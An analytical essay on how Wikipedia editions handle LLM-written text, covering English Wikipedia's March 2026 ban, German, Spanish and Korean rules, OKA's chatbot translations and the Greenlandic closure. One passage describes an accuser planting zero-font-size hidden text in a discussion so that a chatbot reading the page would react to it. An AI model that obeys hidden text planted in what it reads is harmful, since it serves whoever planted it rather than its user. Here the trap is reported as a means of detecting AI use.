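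Once editors establish that someone has a history of adding LLM text, others may undo that person's similar edits without reviewing each one. They may also tag a page for a special deletion process if that person wrote almost all of it. If nobody removes the tag within five days, an administrator checks that the case meets the conditions and deletes the page.

The conditions mostly concern the contributor, who must be blocked for AI use, have become inactive, or have agreed to the cleanup, unless editors on a noticeboard decide that removal is appropriate. The contributions must also match the timing and pattern of edits that are very likely machine-written. Anyone can restore the material, but only after checking it against its sources and fixing any problems.

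When someone has posted 40 articles with 30 citations each, this procedure replaces 100 hours of checking with one investigation of the person's edits. Some accurate material will disappear along with the rest, because nobody has to look for it. The procedure can't help with a new account's first draft, because the account has no earlier edits to investigate.

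## English Wikipedia's ban on machine-written articles

Presumptive removal is based on a more general rule that contributors may not use an LLM to write article text, with two exceptions. English Wikipedia adopted the rule on 20 March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release and after broader proposals had failed.

### From checking to prohibiting

At first, editors mostly wanted people to check LLM text rather than exclude it. According to the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's project page on artificial intelligence, early discussions had found some good in such text, but the page also contains a serious warning never to use it straight from ChatGPT. The article "Artwork title", which began as raw chatbot output, was kept.

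In 2023, editors considered a broad policy on large language models (LLMs), but it never reached consensus. Even this proposal would have let contributors use LLM text if they checked it by hand, including its references, and disclosed which model had produced it. Other editors could have removed text that broke these conditions without discussing it first.

A comprehensive policy also seemed less urgent on Wikipedia than elsewhere. According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, Wikipedia's existing content rules already dealt with many of the problems that led other platforms to write new rules.

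Wikipedia's first dedicated guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) came out of a discussion in October 2025. It took effect on 24 November, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The summary at the top of the page was "Don't do it", and the guideline's only point was that people should not use LLMs "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch".

The guideline left large gaps, since someone could still have a chatbot write five new sections for an existing article or rewrite an old article completely. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder. A proposal to expand it then failed, but the editor who closed the discussion found a consensus for better guidelines in the same spirit.

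Lebleu proposed the text that finally passed, which WikiProject AI Cleanup had helped to write. Quartz gives the result as 40 to 2.

As with G15, a narrow text was easier to pass. The 2023 proposal combined a duty to check, a duty to disclose and a power to remove text, so an editor who disliked any one of these had a reason to vote against all of it. With the March text, editors had one main question to decide, and its exceptions removed the most obvious objections, such as those of people who use a chatbot to correct their grammar. It left the conditions for translation to a separate guideline, so editors did not have to settle those in the same vote. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised the March text to Adair as simple and clear.

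But opinion had also changed. Lebleu said that cautious optimism about LLMs had been giving way to worry, and a suspected AI agent had written several articles weeks before the vote. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person can, even one using an LLM. The failure of the longer follow-up suggests that the wording of a proposal mattered as well as opinion, since most of the worry about LLMs already existed when it failed. It is impossible to know how the same follow-up would have done in late March.

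### What the ban covers

The 22 March 2026 version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) prohibits using LLMs "to generate or rewrite article content". This includes adding a generated paragraph to an existing article and using a chatbot to reword sentences that a person wrote.

The first exception originally let editors use an LLM to suggest "refinements" to their own writing, as long as they reviewed each suggestion and the LLM added no content of its own. Within about a week, editors replaced "refinements" with "basic copyedits", the wording that the Australian publication Information Age quotes. This narrowed the exception considerably, because almost any rewrite could pass for a refinement.

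The 3 June 2026 version of Wikipedia's information page on large language models lists what counts as basic: spelling, punctuation, capitalisation, simple formatting and the smallest stylistic fixes, such as cutting redundant words or splitting an overlong sentence. Suppose the editor writing the article on the bridge engineer asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, and it also rewrites the second paragraph. The editor may use the corrected spelling but not the new paragraph, even if everything in it is true.

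The second exception is for translating articles from other Wikipedias. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the editor must know the foreign language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct, and must check the original article's sources.

People may also use LLMs to help them work on an article, such as by asking for an outline, a critique, or a list of places where the article repeats or contradicts itself. They then decide for themselves what to do with the response. They should not paste LLM output into a draft planning to fix it later.

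### Who has to prove what

The main argument for the ban is that it moves the burden of proof from the reviewer to the contributor. Under the verifiability rule alone, a contributor who was asked for a source could cite whatever a chatbot suggested, and the reviewer then had to show that the source did not support the claim.

The information page explains that the ban lets editors act against LLM text without first identifying an unsupported or biased statement in it. They can nominate an article for deletion because an LLM wrote it, and anyone who wants to keep or restore the text must show that it follows the rules. The page justifies this by an informal "social contract", under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. The ban restores some of the protection that Wikipedia lost when convincing text became quick to produce.

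However, all this applies only if the text's origin is certain or nearly so, and according to a footnote on the same page, very often it isn't. The reviewer therefore has to prove that an LLM wrote the text before the contributor has to prove that it is good.

Whether this saves time depends on how often the reviewer succeeds. Suppose that investigating the origin takes 10 minutes and settles the matter in a share *q* of cases. In the others, the reviewer has to check the sources after all, which takes *T* minutes. The average time per article is then:

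10 + (1 − *q*) × *T*

Without the ban, the review would take *T*, so the ban saves time when *q* × *T* is more than 10 minutes. If a reviewer would otherwise check 30 citations at five minutes each, *T* is 150 minutes, and the investigation needs to establish the text's origin in more than one case in 15. If the reviewer would check only three citations, *T* is 15 minutes, and the investigation must succeed in more than two cases in three. For one added sentence with one citation, *T* is five minutes, so reading the source is quicker than investigating the origin.

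By this reasoning, the ban saves volunteers the least time on the worst articles, because checking the first few citations is enough to reject them. It saves the most time on long articles whose citations mostly support the text. Readers also lose the most when those articles are removed, because they contain more accurate material.

The calculation leaves out two advantages. One admission can settle the origin of dozens of articles, as in the information page's example of a prolific author who says, when asked, that the articles are AI-generated. The ban may also persuade some people not to post LLM text, as Wiki Education's warnings to students probably did. The Wikipedia-wide fall that Lebleu reported came in early 2026, so the March ban can explain little of it.

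The ban may also make people less honest. Under the 2023 proposal, contributors who named the model and checked its output could have kept the text. Now the same disclosure gives other editors the proof they need to remove it. The information page still asks people to mention LLM use in their edit summaries. This is harmless for a permitted translation, but for a new section it means admitting to breaking the ban. A careful user who hides LLM use will probably do better than an equally careful one who discloses it.

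### Sanctions and accusations

Editors need stronger evidence to punish a person than to question a text. The guideline warns that some people write like LLMs, and it requires more than stylistic or linguistic signs to justify sanctions. Alex Lum, an Australian administrator, told Information Age that many volunteers point to em dashes as a sign of AI, although Wikipedia's style calls for them. Lum said other contributors make their use of AI obvious, for instance by linking to ChatGPT instead of a Wikipedia page.

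Before imposing sanctions, editors should consider whether the text follows the content rules and what else the person has edited recently. These checks protect innocent people, but they mean reviewers must still read sources, which the ban was supposed to make unnecessary. Editors have almost no way to enforce the ban against someone who checks a chatbot's claims, rewrites its stock phrases and doesn't admit to using it, though such a person may also be doing little harm.

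WikiProject AI Cleanup has a noticeboard for cleaning up LLM text, where editors can deal with a contributor's edits together instead of arguing about them on dozens of talk pages. Editors may strike out or collapse talk-page comments that a chatbot obviously wrote, and someone who keeps posting them can be blocked or banned. A blocked editor should not ask a chatbot for help with the appeal, since administrators are likely to reject a request that merely appears AI-written. That is a lower standard of proof than the guideline sets for sanctions.

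Some editors are wrongly accused of adding AI-generated content to articles. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Discourse, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused over an article that was mostly the editor's own work. English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the elected panel that handles the most serious disputes, summarily dismissed the editor's complaint. The Wikimedia Foundation's Trust and Safety team rejected a second complaint without giving a reason.

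The same editor describes another contributor who had to deny four times that they had used AI. The contributor had written about Fern Cave, a site of cultural significance to the Modoc people of California. The accuser had hidden text in the discussion by setting its font size to zero. A person reading the page would not see it, but a chatbot might respond to it if the contributor pasted in the whole discussion and asked for a reply. The contributor's answers showed no sign of this.

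This account comes from one editor who is still in dispute with Wikipedia, and it doesn't show how common such cases are. The hidden text doesn't prove much either, because someone who writes their own replies may still have used a chatbot for the article. But the complaint does show a weakness in the procedure. An accused editor can defend a claim by quoting its source but has no comparable way to prove they wrote a sentence themselves. Drafts and notes may help, if the editor kept any.

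### Editors who use LLMs

The best evidence for the opposing case comes from editors who had found LLMs useful. For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used LLMs for their edits, 11 in recorded conversations of about an hour and five by email. Nine had been on Wikipedia for more than five years, and several had made tens of thousands of edits. The interviews took place before the ban, when editors had to work out for themselves what was acceptable.

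The experienced editors mostly said that LLMs let them do more. One had created articles that would probably not exist otherwise. Another had nobody to ask about the code for some graphs and got ChatGPT to suggest software packages. A third learned from ChatGPT that someone had crossed a particular vegetable to produce a hybrid. The article did not mention this, so he checked that it was correct and added it. He also said that fewer people had needed to clean up after him over the past two years.

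Newcomers also benefited from LLMs. One had to pay for transport to visit a library, so he asked an LLM about a subject before deciding whether to go. Another, whose native language wasn't English, used ChatGPT to proofread.

But LLMs let the newcomers write articles before they had learned to judge them. Beginners on Wikipedia have traditionally started with small jobs, such as correcting grammar, and learned its standards from other editors' reactions. With a chatbot, they can skip to the hardest job, but they then have to decide what to keep. One newcomer read the output several times but could not tell which parts were needed until another editor pointed out what was wrong. An editor with 20 years' experience said he could quickly accept or reject each suggestion, while a new user would "just accept, accept, accept".

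A newcomer who submitted a draft was told almost immediately that it looked LLM-written and was unwelcome. Another editor praised a veteran for copyediting a section "better than he had ever seen before", when ChatGPT had done the work. Another veteran said that nobody had noticed his use of LLMs, because he edited the output heavily.

These accounts are limited evidence of quality because Zhou and colleagues relied on what people said about their own edits and did not compare the edits with their sources. Fewer corrections to an editor's work may mean that the work has improved or that its mistakes have become harder to see. Some of what the study reports about newcomers is the opinion of veteran editors.

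Still, the ban rules out some uses of AI that the interviewed editors found helpful. The articles drafted with AI would break the rule, and the copyedit that won praise probably would too, because another editor had written the section and the exception covers only one's own writing. Much of what the editors found useful remains allowed, including help with code, research before a library visit and basic proofreading.

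Wikipedia could instead have allowed only experienced editors to use LLMs, just as it allows only established accounts to publish articles directly. The interviews give some support for such a rule, since the skill that matters is judging the output. But edit counts are a poor measure of that skill, and reviewers would have to check whether each trusted editor was still reading everything the chatbot produced. A uniform ban is easier to apply, and it keeps beginners from taking on the task they were least ready for, which is judging the output. However, it also restricts experienced editors who check every word.

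### Rules in other languages

German Wikipedia banned LLM text five weeks before the English edition, in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. Its editors approved the ban by 208 votes to 108, according to *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), a brochure from Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation that supports Wikipedia. Some opponents argued that such a far-reaching decision needed a two-thirds majority. The ban had 65.8% support and would have reached two-thirds with eight more votes in favour.

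The German rule covers text that an LLM has created or edited, on discussion pages as well as in articles. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, contributors may still use AI for research, for spelling and grammar, and for translations that they check completely, but they may not copy other suggestions for wording. Repeat offenders face permanent blocks, but only if the evidence is very clear. When in doubt, administrators should not block anyone.

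The German opponents raised objections that also apply to the English ban. One voter called the proposal well-intentioned but unenforceable without a way to detect machine-written text. heise's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* reports that others said editors should judge a text by its quality, not by how someone produced it. Quality would be the better test if reviewers could check it quickly, but their shortage of time is the main reason for having a ban.

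heise also points to a problem with sources. The German rule excludes recognisably AI-generated texts as references, yet many reputable journals now let researchers use LLMs to prepare their papers, as long as they say so. An honest disclosure could therefore make a good paper harder to cite.

Spanish Wikipedia appears to have the strictest rule of the large editions. WrittenlyHub's *Why Wikipedia Can Reject AI and Still Stay Essential* describes a ban without English Wikipedia's exceptions for copyediting and translation. This claim needs confirmation, because the source is a marketing article written with AI assistance and carries a warning that it may contain errors. The date of the Spanish decision is also unclear.

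Korean Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, have been using an AI tool called WikiVault since April 2025. It translates and creates articles and fits them to Wikipedia's style. Wikimedia Deutschland describes it as very popular there. Its inventor, Ykhwong, presents it as a way to help beginners get started, not as a replacement for editors.

| Edition | Date | What it adopted | Permitted AI help with text |
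|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24 November 2025 | Guideline against generating new articles from scratch | Not specified |
| English | 20 March 2026 | Ban on generating or rewriting article content | Basic copyedits to one's own writing; translation |
| German | 15 February 2026 | Ban on LLM text in articles and discussions | Spelling and grammar; fully checked translation |
| Spanish | Unclear | Ban, according to WrittenlyHub | None |
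| Korean | April 2025 | WikiVault, a tool rather than a rule | Translating and creating articles |

The English and German bans are similar, but editors reached them differently. In the German vote, 316 people took part and were divided. Just over 40 people joined the English discussion and almost all agreed, although the English edition has far more contributors. A small group of volunteers who deal with LLM text every week may be the best judges of the problem, but it is less clear that they speak for people who use LLMs quietly, who would have had to identify themselves to object.

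### Accuracy and human authorship

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, sits on the Wikimedia Foundation's board but has no power to set the English edition's content rules. In August 2025, editors rejected his suggestion of using AI for reviewing after ChatGPT failed a basic test of Wikipedia's policies, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025).

In June 2026, Wales told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly because "you can't really trust it enough", as Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. He said that newer models invented fewer facts but that the problem was still "very, very bad". He thought AI agents could usefully alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

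Wales was talking about software that edits by itself, whereas the ban also applies to people who paste in a chatbot's text. His reason also depends on the models' accuracy, which is improving. The information page similarly argues that text that is 90% right and 10% false is a huge problem for an encyclopedia. But Walden and colleagues compared biographies with their sources and found that existing articles do not set a very high standard. A future LLM that cited its sources correctly could well meet that standard.

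Some supporters of the ban would not change their minds if that happened. Barkeep49, an influential editor who wrote an early essay on the challenges AI would bring, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write their content, and hoped readers would come to see the advantages. David Lovett, another veteran, wanted an even stricter rule because the internet was already "awash with slop".

The argument about reviewers' time falls in between. More accurate models would leave fewer errors in each article, but reviewers would have to check more citations to find each one. A reviewer without time for that could accept the article only by trusting the model or the person who posted it.

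## AI translation on English and Korean Wikipedia

Reviewers can also check a translation against the original article in another language. English Wikipedia's ban exempts translation, and before editors adopted the ban, two programmes had used LLMs to translate thousands of articles. A Swiss non-profit, the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), paid people to translate with chatbots. On Korean Wikipedia, volunteers used WikiVault, a tool that one of them had built. In early 2026, English editors threatened to block OKA's translators if they kept making errors, and Korean editors kept WikiVault but limited how much each person could use it.

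### OKA's paid translators

OKA began in 2022 with ordinary machine translation and later switched to chatbots. In January 2026 its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, wrote on English Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard that more than 80 people had created over 13,000 articles with OKA's support, 4,800 of them in English.

OKA's *Instructions for editors* describes the process. The translator picks an article, often from a list that OKA ranks by priority, and checks that English Wikipedia doesn't already have a version and that the references are good enough. The translator then pastes the article's source code, including its links and footnotes, into a chatbot below a ready-made prompt. The prompt tells the chatbot to adapt the formatting without adding or omitting any content. The translator copies the result into a Wikipedia draft, proofreads it and checks every link, template and reference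 by hand.

OKA tells its translators that LLMs get more than 90% of the text right and invent content only "in rare cases". It also says its editors are usually new to Wikipedia, so the people checking the translations were usually beginners. In Zhou and colleagues' interviews, beginners were the least able to judge a chatbot's output.

A job posting quoted in 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. Zimmermann replied that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quota, and that $397 is the trial-period rate. Some editors called the pay exploitative, while another calculated that it was well above average incomes in Nigeria and India.

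For reviewers, the expected output matters more than the pay. It leaves a translator working 40 hours a week between two and eight hours per article, and OKA's own evaluation suggests that this is too little. In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia blog Diff, Zimmermann reports that OKA analysed 1,068 hours of work on 119 translations in ten language pairs in late 2025, or about nine hours per translation. Those articles may have been unusually long, but even a translator with the lowest expected output would have had only eight hours for each.

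In the same evaluation, translators changed 27% of the chatbots' text before publishing it. About three quarters of the corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses already in the original. Between 5 and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. These figures cover only what the translators noticed, so they are weak evidence about the errors that reached readers.

### What editors found in the translations

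One draft traced the French La Bourdonnaye family to a lordship in Trégomar, in Brittany, and cited page 147 of a book. Lebleu looked up the page and found a list of families from Cadelac to Cado, which didn't include La Bourdonnaye. The book does mention the family on page 114, but that page doesn't connect it with Trégomar, so correcting the page number would still have left the claim unsupported. A reviewer who only searched the book for the family's name would have found it and might have accepted the citation.

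Other errors were easier to find. One translation had a block of text under the heading "River transport", although the same section of the French article was empty. Anyone who opens both articles can see this, even without knowing much French. But comparing a translation with its original doesn't show whether the claims are verifiable. If the French article has a bad citation, a faithful translation will repeat it, and the reviewer can only discover this by reading the cited source.

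Zimmermann, by contrast, thinks the main risk arises when translators act as editors and add content or fill gaps, rather than from translation itself. In the case he considers most serious, a translator added material that was not in the original and cited an irrelevant page for it. He admits that the AI draft made this easier to miss.

In October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, editors were already objecting to OKA's machine-translation errors, duplicate articles and translators with poor English. Zimmermann says LLMs produced clearer first drafts. But the clearer prose also removed a warning sign, since reviewers could take a clumsy sentence as evidence that nobody had read the page carefully.

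Nobody knows how common serious errors were. Zimmermann writes that editors flagged well under 1% of OKA's articles for problems of this kind, and argues that systematic failures would have led to mass deletions. Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking out bad cases, and quickly found errors. Both accounts can be true, because the share of articles that editors flag depends on how many they check:

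flagged share = share checked closely × share of those found faulty

If editors had closely checked one article in 100 and found half of those faulty, they would have flagged only 0.5% of all the articles. No one checked a random sample of the 4,800 English articles, which would have given a reliable estimate of the share that were faulty.

Such a sample would have taken a lot of time. One editor on the noticeboard reported spending an hour trying to verify four sources. At that rate, an article with 30 citations would take seven and a half hours to check, almost as long as OKA's translators needed to produce one.

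The draft queue did not provide the missing check on translations. A volunteer who had accepted a few OKA articles there said the articles had seemed fine, but that investigating translation quality felt beyond the queue's purpose. Zimmermann had warned in 2024 that sending all of OKA's several thousand articles a year through the queue would "completely clog the process".

### The four-warning restriction

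On 23 January 2026 an editor proposed special rules for OKA's translators. The first rule would allow them to add only what they had checked against the cited source. Piotr Konieczny, who defended OKA throughout the discussion, objected that Wikipedia had never required this of translators. He saw translation as copying content that another community had already accepted, much like splitting a long article in two. He argued that translating would take more effort than writing from scratch if translators had to track down every offline book.

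His argument works only if the translation is a copy of the original. If a chatbot may have added footnotes, a citation to an obscure book in the English text is no longer evidence that a French editor consulted the book. The proposer had already told another editor, who also thought the rule might be too strict, that Wikipedians could no longer assume OKA's offline citations were accurate. Lebleu suggested that, at a minimum, translators should check every source that the original did not cite.

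404 Media reports that editors agreed that a translator who receives four correct warnings within six months about content that fails verification will be blocked if anyone finds another example. Editors may then delete that translator's work without checking each claim, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

The restriction lets editors deal with a careless translator more quickly, but someone still has to find five failures. A translator who publishes 5 to 20 articles a week will publish 130 to 520 in six months. If editors closely check one in 50, they will read about three to ten, so a translator at the slower end could make serious errors in every article and still not be blocked.

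Zimmermann accepted the restriction, though he would have preferred one standard for everyone. He says OKA now tells translators to leave out any sentence whose sources they have not checked themselves. But on 21 April 2026, OKA's published instructions still allowed them to translate a poorly sourced article in full and find additional sources for it, which is the kind of editorial work he considers risky.

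OKA has also been testing a second LLM that compares each translation with the original, and is considering peer review before publication. The second LLM could catch something like the "River transport" text, but it cannot catch a false citation already in the original article, because the two texts would agree. Zimmermann presents it as an addition to human review, not a replacement.

### How WikiVault works

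One Korean Wikipedia editor estimated that the edition had about 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only 2.5% as many active contributors, or four times as many articles per contributor. Translation was the obvious way to fill gaps, and editors had a strong reason to want help with it, but existing tools mishandled Wikipedia's templates and mixed up the levels of politeness that Korean grammar requires.

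Ted Yoo, a Korean Wikipedian, developed the tool, according to Wikipedia's *WikiVault* page. Wikimedia Korea, the local association, helped fund and test it. Another page titled *WikiVault*, the editor grapesurgeon's English summary of the documentation, gives the release date as 25 April 2025 and the LLM as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A user selects all or part of an English article. WikiVault looks for Korean equivalents of the article's links and templates, has the LLM translate the text, and tidies up the code. It displays the original and the translation side by side, and the user can edit the translation and publish it. A second feature drafts articles from web searches, but hardly anyone used it. One editor tried it for an article on a Korean stew, gochujang-jjigae. The feature found only blogs and columns that Wikipedia doesn't accept as sources, so the editor had to start the search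 again.

The developers built in several safeguards. Users had to switch the tool on in their settings, because the developers expected that people might otherwise create large numbers of articles and leave the cleanup to others. The tool handled one request at a time, and a notice told users that they must verify the translation. At Wikimedia Korea's request, the software also attached a public tag to every edit made with WikiVault.

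### What 55 editors produced

The tags let researchers measure what the tool did. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews of about an hour each with ten WikiVault users, and on an analysis of Korean Wikipedia's edit and pageview logs up to 23 February 2026, almost ten months after the release.

They also compared articles in matched pairs. They matched 1,767 existing articles edited with WikiVault to articles of similar length, readership and subject that had not been edited with it. They paired 4,360 new WikiVault articles with other new articles from the same week and broad subject area, all of which had an English counterpart.

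Yoo, who developed the tool, co-wrote the study. The researchers say that one interviewee became a co-author after being interviewed and did not analyse that interview. They interviewed nobody who had avoided the tool, so the interviews probably lean in its favour. The counts come from public logs and are less open to this bias.

| Measure | All of Korean Wikipedia | With WikiVault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
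| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.1% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.6% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Added content | 814 million bytes | 220 million bytes | 27.0% |

The average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes, versus about 400 for other edits. Users created an average of 138 articles each, but only about 20 people used the tool in a typical month. Wikimedia Deutschland described WikiVault as very popular, which fits its output better than its number of users. Nearly 80% of users had made more than 1,000 edits before first trying it.

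Song and colleagues also report that pages edited with WikiVault received 36.6% of all pageviews. This figure counts every view of a page, even if an editor used WikiVault to add only one paragraph, so it doesn't show that WikiVault wrote a third of what Koreans read. The total of 8.8 million views, about six for every edit, also looks too low and may cover only part of the site.

### Length, readers and accuracy

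New articles made with WikiVault were 68% longer than matched articles at first and still 65% longer twelve weeks later. In the week of creation, they were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have some text removed, though translators may often have been tidying up their own work. After that, editors removed little. The following week, people were slightly less likely to edit the WikiVault articles than the matched ones. Either the text was mostly acceptable or few people had read it closely, and it isn't possible to tell which from the logs.

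In the week after a WikiVault edit to an existing article, the chance that a person edited the article again was 8.2 percentage points higher than for its matched article. By the fourth week, the difference was no longer statistically significant. These figures seem to include edits by translators who came back to fix their own work, so they don't measure independent review.

Relative to the week before the edit, these existing articles became about nine times as long as their matches in the week of the edit, but only 2.6 times as long four weeks later. Volunteers cutting bad translations can explain little of this drop, because most of it came in the first week, when WikiVault articles were only 5.4 percentage points more likely than their matches to lose any text. Some of the drop may come from how the researchers measured length.

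Readership rose too, but the evidence is weaker. Four weeks after the edit, existing articles had about twice as many views as their matches, though the margin of error runs from 1.06 to 3.8 times. Editors may also have chosen subjects that were already becoming more popular. New articles had almost 30% more views than their matches in the first two weeks, but about half as many by weeks 11 and 12.

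None of these figures measures accuracy, because the researchers did not compare the translations with the English originals or the cited sources. One interviewee checked references that were freely available online but said of the rest, "Ultimately, you have to trust it." But Walden and colleagues found no support in the cited pages for about a quarter of the claims in English biographies. Even a perfect translation would bring such unsupported claims into Korean, with footnotes that are harder for Korean readers to check.

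Translators also brought over the English edition's editorial choices. One administrator objected to phrases such as "one of the world's best" for an athlete, which he considered not neutral enough for Korean Wikipedia even with a source. He had also noticed more editors treating English Wikipedia's style as correct. Volunteers responded by organising an event to write about Korean subjects, for which WikiVault is of little use. The researchers found no overall drop in new content on subjects that English Wikipedia doesn't cover.

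### The backlog and the daily limit

Korean volunteers already had a category for unreviewed translations and used to hold events to repair them. WikiVault produced more translations than volunteers could repair at these events. One interviewee counted 3,366 articles still in the category. Editors created a separate category for WikiVault's articles and formed a team to work through them, but the backlog persisted.

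The study doesn't report how many articles the team reviewed or how long each one took, but a rough estimate of the daily review rate is possible. WikiVault's users created 7,607 articles in 299 days, or about 25 a day. If all 3,366 unreviewed articles came from WikiVault and were counted at the end of this period, volunteers would have reviewed the other 4,241, or about 14 a day, and the backlog would have grown by about 11 a day. To stop that growth, the community would have had to cut production by more than 40% or find many more reviewers. Both assumptions are uncertain, because the category may include other translations and the interviewee may have counted later.

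Editors also meant different things by "reviewed". One newcomer compared each passage with the English original and a second machine translation. A veteran of more than ten years usually published straight away and put the review on a personal to-do list. A third editor saw little need for extensive review, because WikiVault's prose was hard to tell from their own.

As the backlog grew, an editor who valued WikiVault feared that someone would propose banning AI altogether, and suggested limiting daily translations instead. The proposal also let administrators cut off anyone who abused the tool. After a public debate, the community introduced a daily limit on each user's requests to the tool on 23 February 2026.

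The study's data end on the same day, so they can't show whether the limit worked. Its design has one clear weakness. If *n* people use the tool on a given day and each may translate *L* articles, the most they can produce is:

daily production = *n* × *L*

Seven users with a limit of two articles each can publish 14, which matches the estimated review rate. If seven more people start using WikiVault, the maximum doubles to 28, but the number of reviewers may not change. A limit per person restrains the heaviest users but does not cap the total, which a shared daily quota would do. Letting users publish a new translation only after someone had reviewed an earlier one would tie production directly to review.

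All these limits depend on the tags. Without the tags, the community would have known that it had too many unreviewed translations, but not how many came from WikiVault or who had posted them. But a tag doesn't show whether the text is correct, and a strict limit gives users a reason to avoid being tagged. They could paste the same English article into an ordinary chatbot and publish the translation without a tag.

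### What explains the difference

| | OKA on English Wikipedia | WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Translators | Paid, usually new to Wikipedia | Volunteers, mostly experienced |
| Articles | 4,800 in just over three years | 7,607 in about ten months |
| Original language | Several, including French and Spanish | English |
| Ways to find the work | Notices on user and talk pages, public list | Automatic tag on every edit |
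| Response | Blocks after repeated failures | Review team and daily limit |

Editors looked for false citations in OKA's articles and found them, but no one has published a similar check of WikiVault's. The evidence therefore doesn't show that WikiVault's translations were better. The two communities clearly differed in how they dealt with the work.

Both programmes had an original to compare with, so that cannot explain the difference. The language of the original may matter more. Korean reviewers needed to read only English, while English reviewers faced articles translated from French, Spanish, Portuguese and German. One editor on the noticeboard pointed out that only someone more or less fully bilingual can find the subtler errors. This could explain why OKA's articles caused so much trouble despite being so few. They made up less than 2% of new articles in the English edition, if it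 received about 2,000 a week, as patrollers once reported.

The tags probably helped the Korean community act sooner. It limited WikiVault within ten months, whereas English editors had been complaining about OKA for more than three years. OKA also disclosed its work, but in a way that left more to argue about than a tag that software adds automatically. Zimmermann says every article carries a notice on its talk page and appears in a public list. Some editors disputed how consistently OKA's translators did this, and one was still asking for a full list to audit.

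Experience may also have helped WikiVault's users, most of whom already knew Korean Wikipedia's rules. But the veteran who published first and planned to review later shows that editors who know how to check a translation don't always do it. The study included too few newcomers to compare them with experienced editors.

Pay gave OKA's translators a motive that volunteers lack, and the output expected of them may have encouraged haste. But a convenient tool seems to be enough for unpaid volunteers to overwhelm reviewers. OKA's translators averaged about 160 articles each, across all languages, over more than three years, while WikiVault's users averaged nearly as many in ten months. These averages are rough, since many of OKA's translators may have stayed only briefly.

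Neither programme asked for approval before it started, so community control here means only control after launch. Zimmermann said he hadn't realised that editors expected to be asked. WikiVault's developers deliberately released the tool before announcing it, to avoid what one of them called an "exhausting and unproductive" argument about AI. Once the programmes were running, Korean editors could get the software changed, which let them slow everyone down without accusing anybody. English editors had no control over ChatGPT or Claude, so they could only act against individual translators, and only after someone had found the errors.

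Control over the software and automatic tags are the best supported of these explanations, because they made the daily limit possible. The two cases also differ in language, size and pay, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed. The limit and the review team also relied on volunteers Korean Wikipedia already had, who could read the originals and knew the local rules.

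## Small language editions with few or no reviewers

Greenlandic Wikipedia had almost no volunteers to review its articles. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, an Inuit language, and most of Greenland's population uses it every day, but hardly any of them edited the encyclopedia. Its one active administrator, Kenneth Wehr, is a German who learned the language as a student.

### The closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia

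*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Judah, 2025, MIT Technology Review) reports that when Wehr took charge of the Greenlandic edition in about 2021, it had some 1,500 articles, and he began by deleting almost all of them. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written virtually every article, and a growing number had pasted in machine translations. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Anyone might notice that error, but only someone who reads Greenlandic can tell that a sentence contains words that don't exist.

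Wehr started deleting before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots can't have caused the original problem. But chatbots and newer translation tools made it easier to add more text of the same kind, which he had to keep removing. No other editor could read the pages, so only he could judge whether his deletions were right.

Wehr eventually asked for the edition to be closed. The Language Committee, a group of linguists and volunteers that decides which editions open and close, agreed on 12 September 2025. In its decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee blamed early experimental translators and later tools such as Google Translate for text that "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language". It also noted that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, that the edition had barely grown in five years, and that people in Greenland seemed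 to view the project negatively. Better translation software would not have solved these problems. The committee moved the remaining content to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop trial editions.

### How common the problem is

Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Judah also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. The African figures are impressions, and volunteers who spend their time repairing bad translations may overestimate how common they are.

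*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of language editions, gives a firmer count for Swahili. It flagged articles created with Wikipedia's own translation tool, which leaves a tag, and articles that appeared to be mainly the work of bots. These made up 44 of the 106 Swahili articles in the sample (41.5%), compared with 7% or less in most European editions. The count doesn't measure the articles' quality, and it misses text that people pasted in from an outside translator, as they did in the Greenlandic edition.

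### Scots and Cebuano

Scots Wikipedia shows that an edition can fill up with poor text without any LLM. In August 2020 it emerged that an American teenager who did not speak Scots, a close relative of English, had created nearly 23,000 of its articles. Verdict reports that the teenager made more than 100,000 edits between 2013 and 2020, apparently in good faith. The teenager replaced individual English words with Scots ones, sometimes the wrong ones, and left the English grammar as it was. This works out to about 40 edits a day for seven years, which one determined person can manage by hand.

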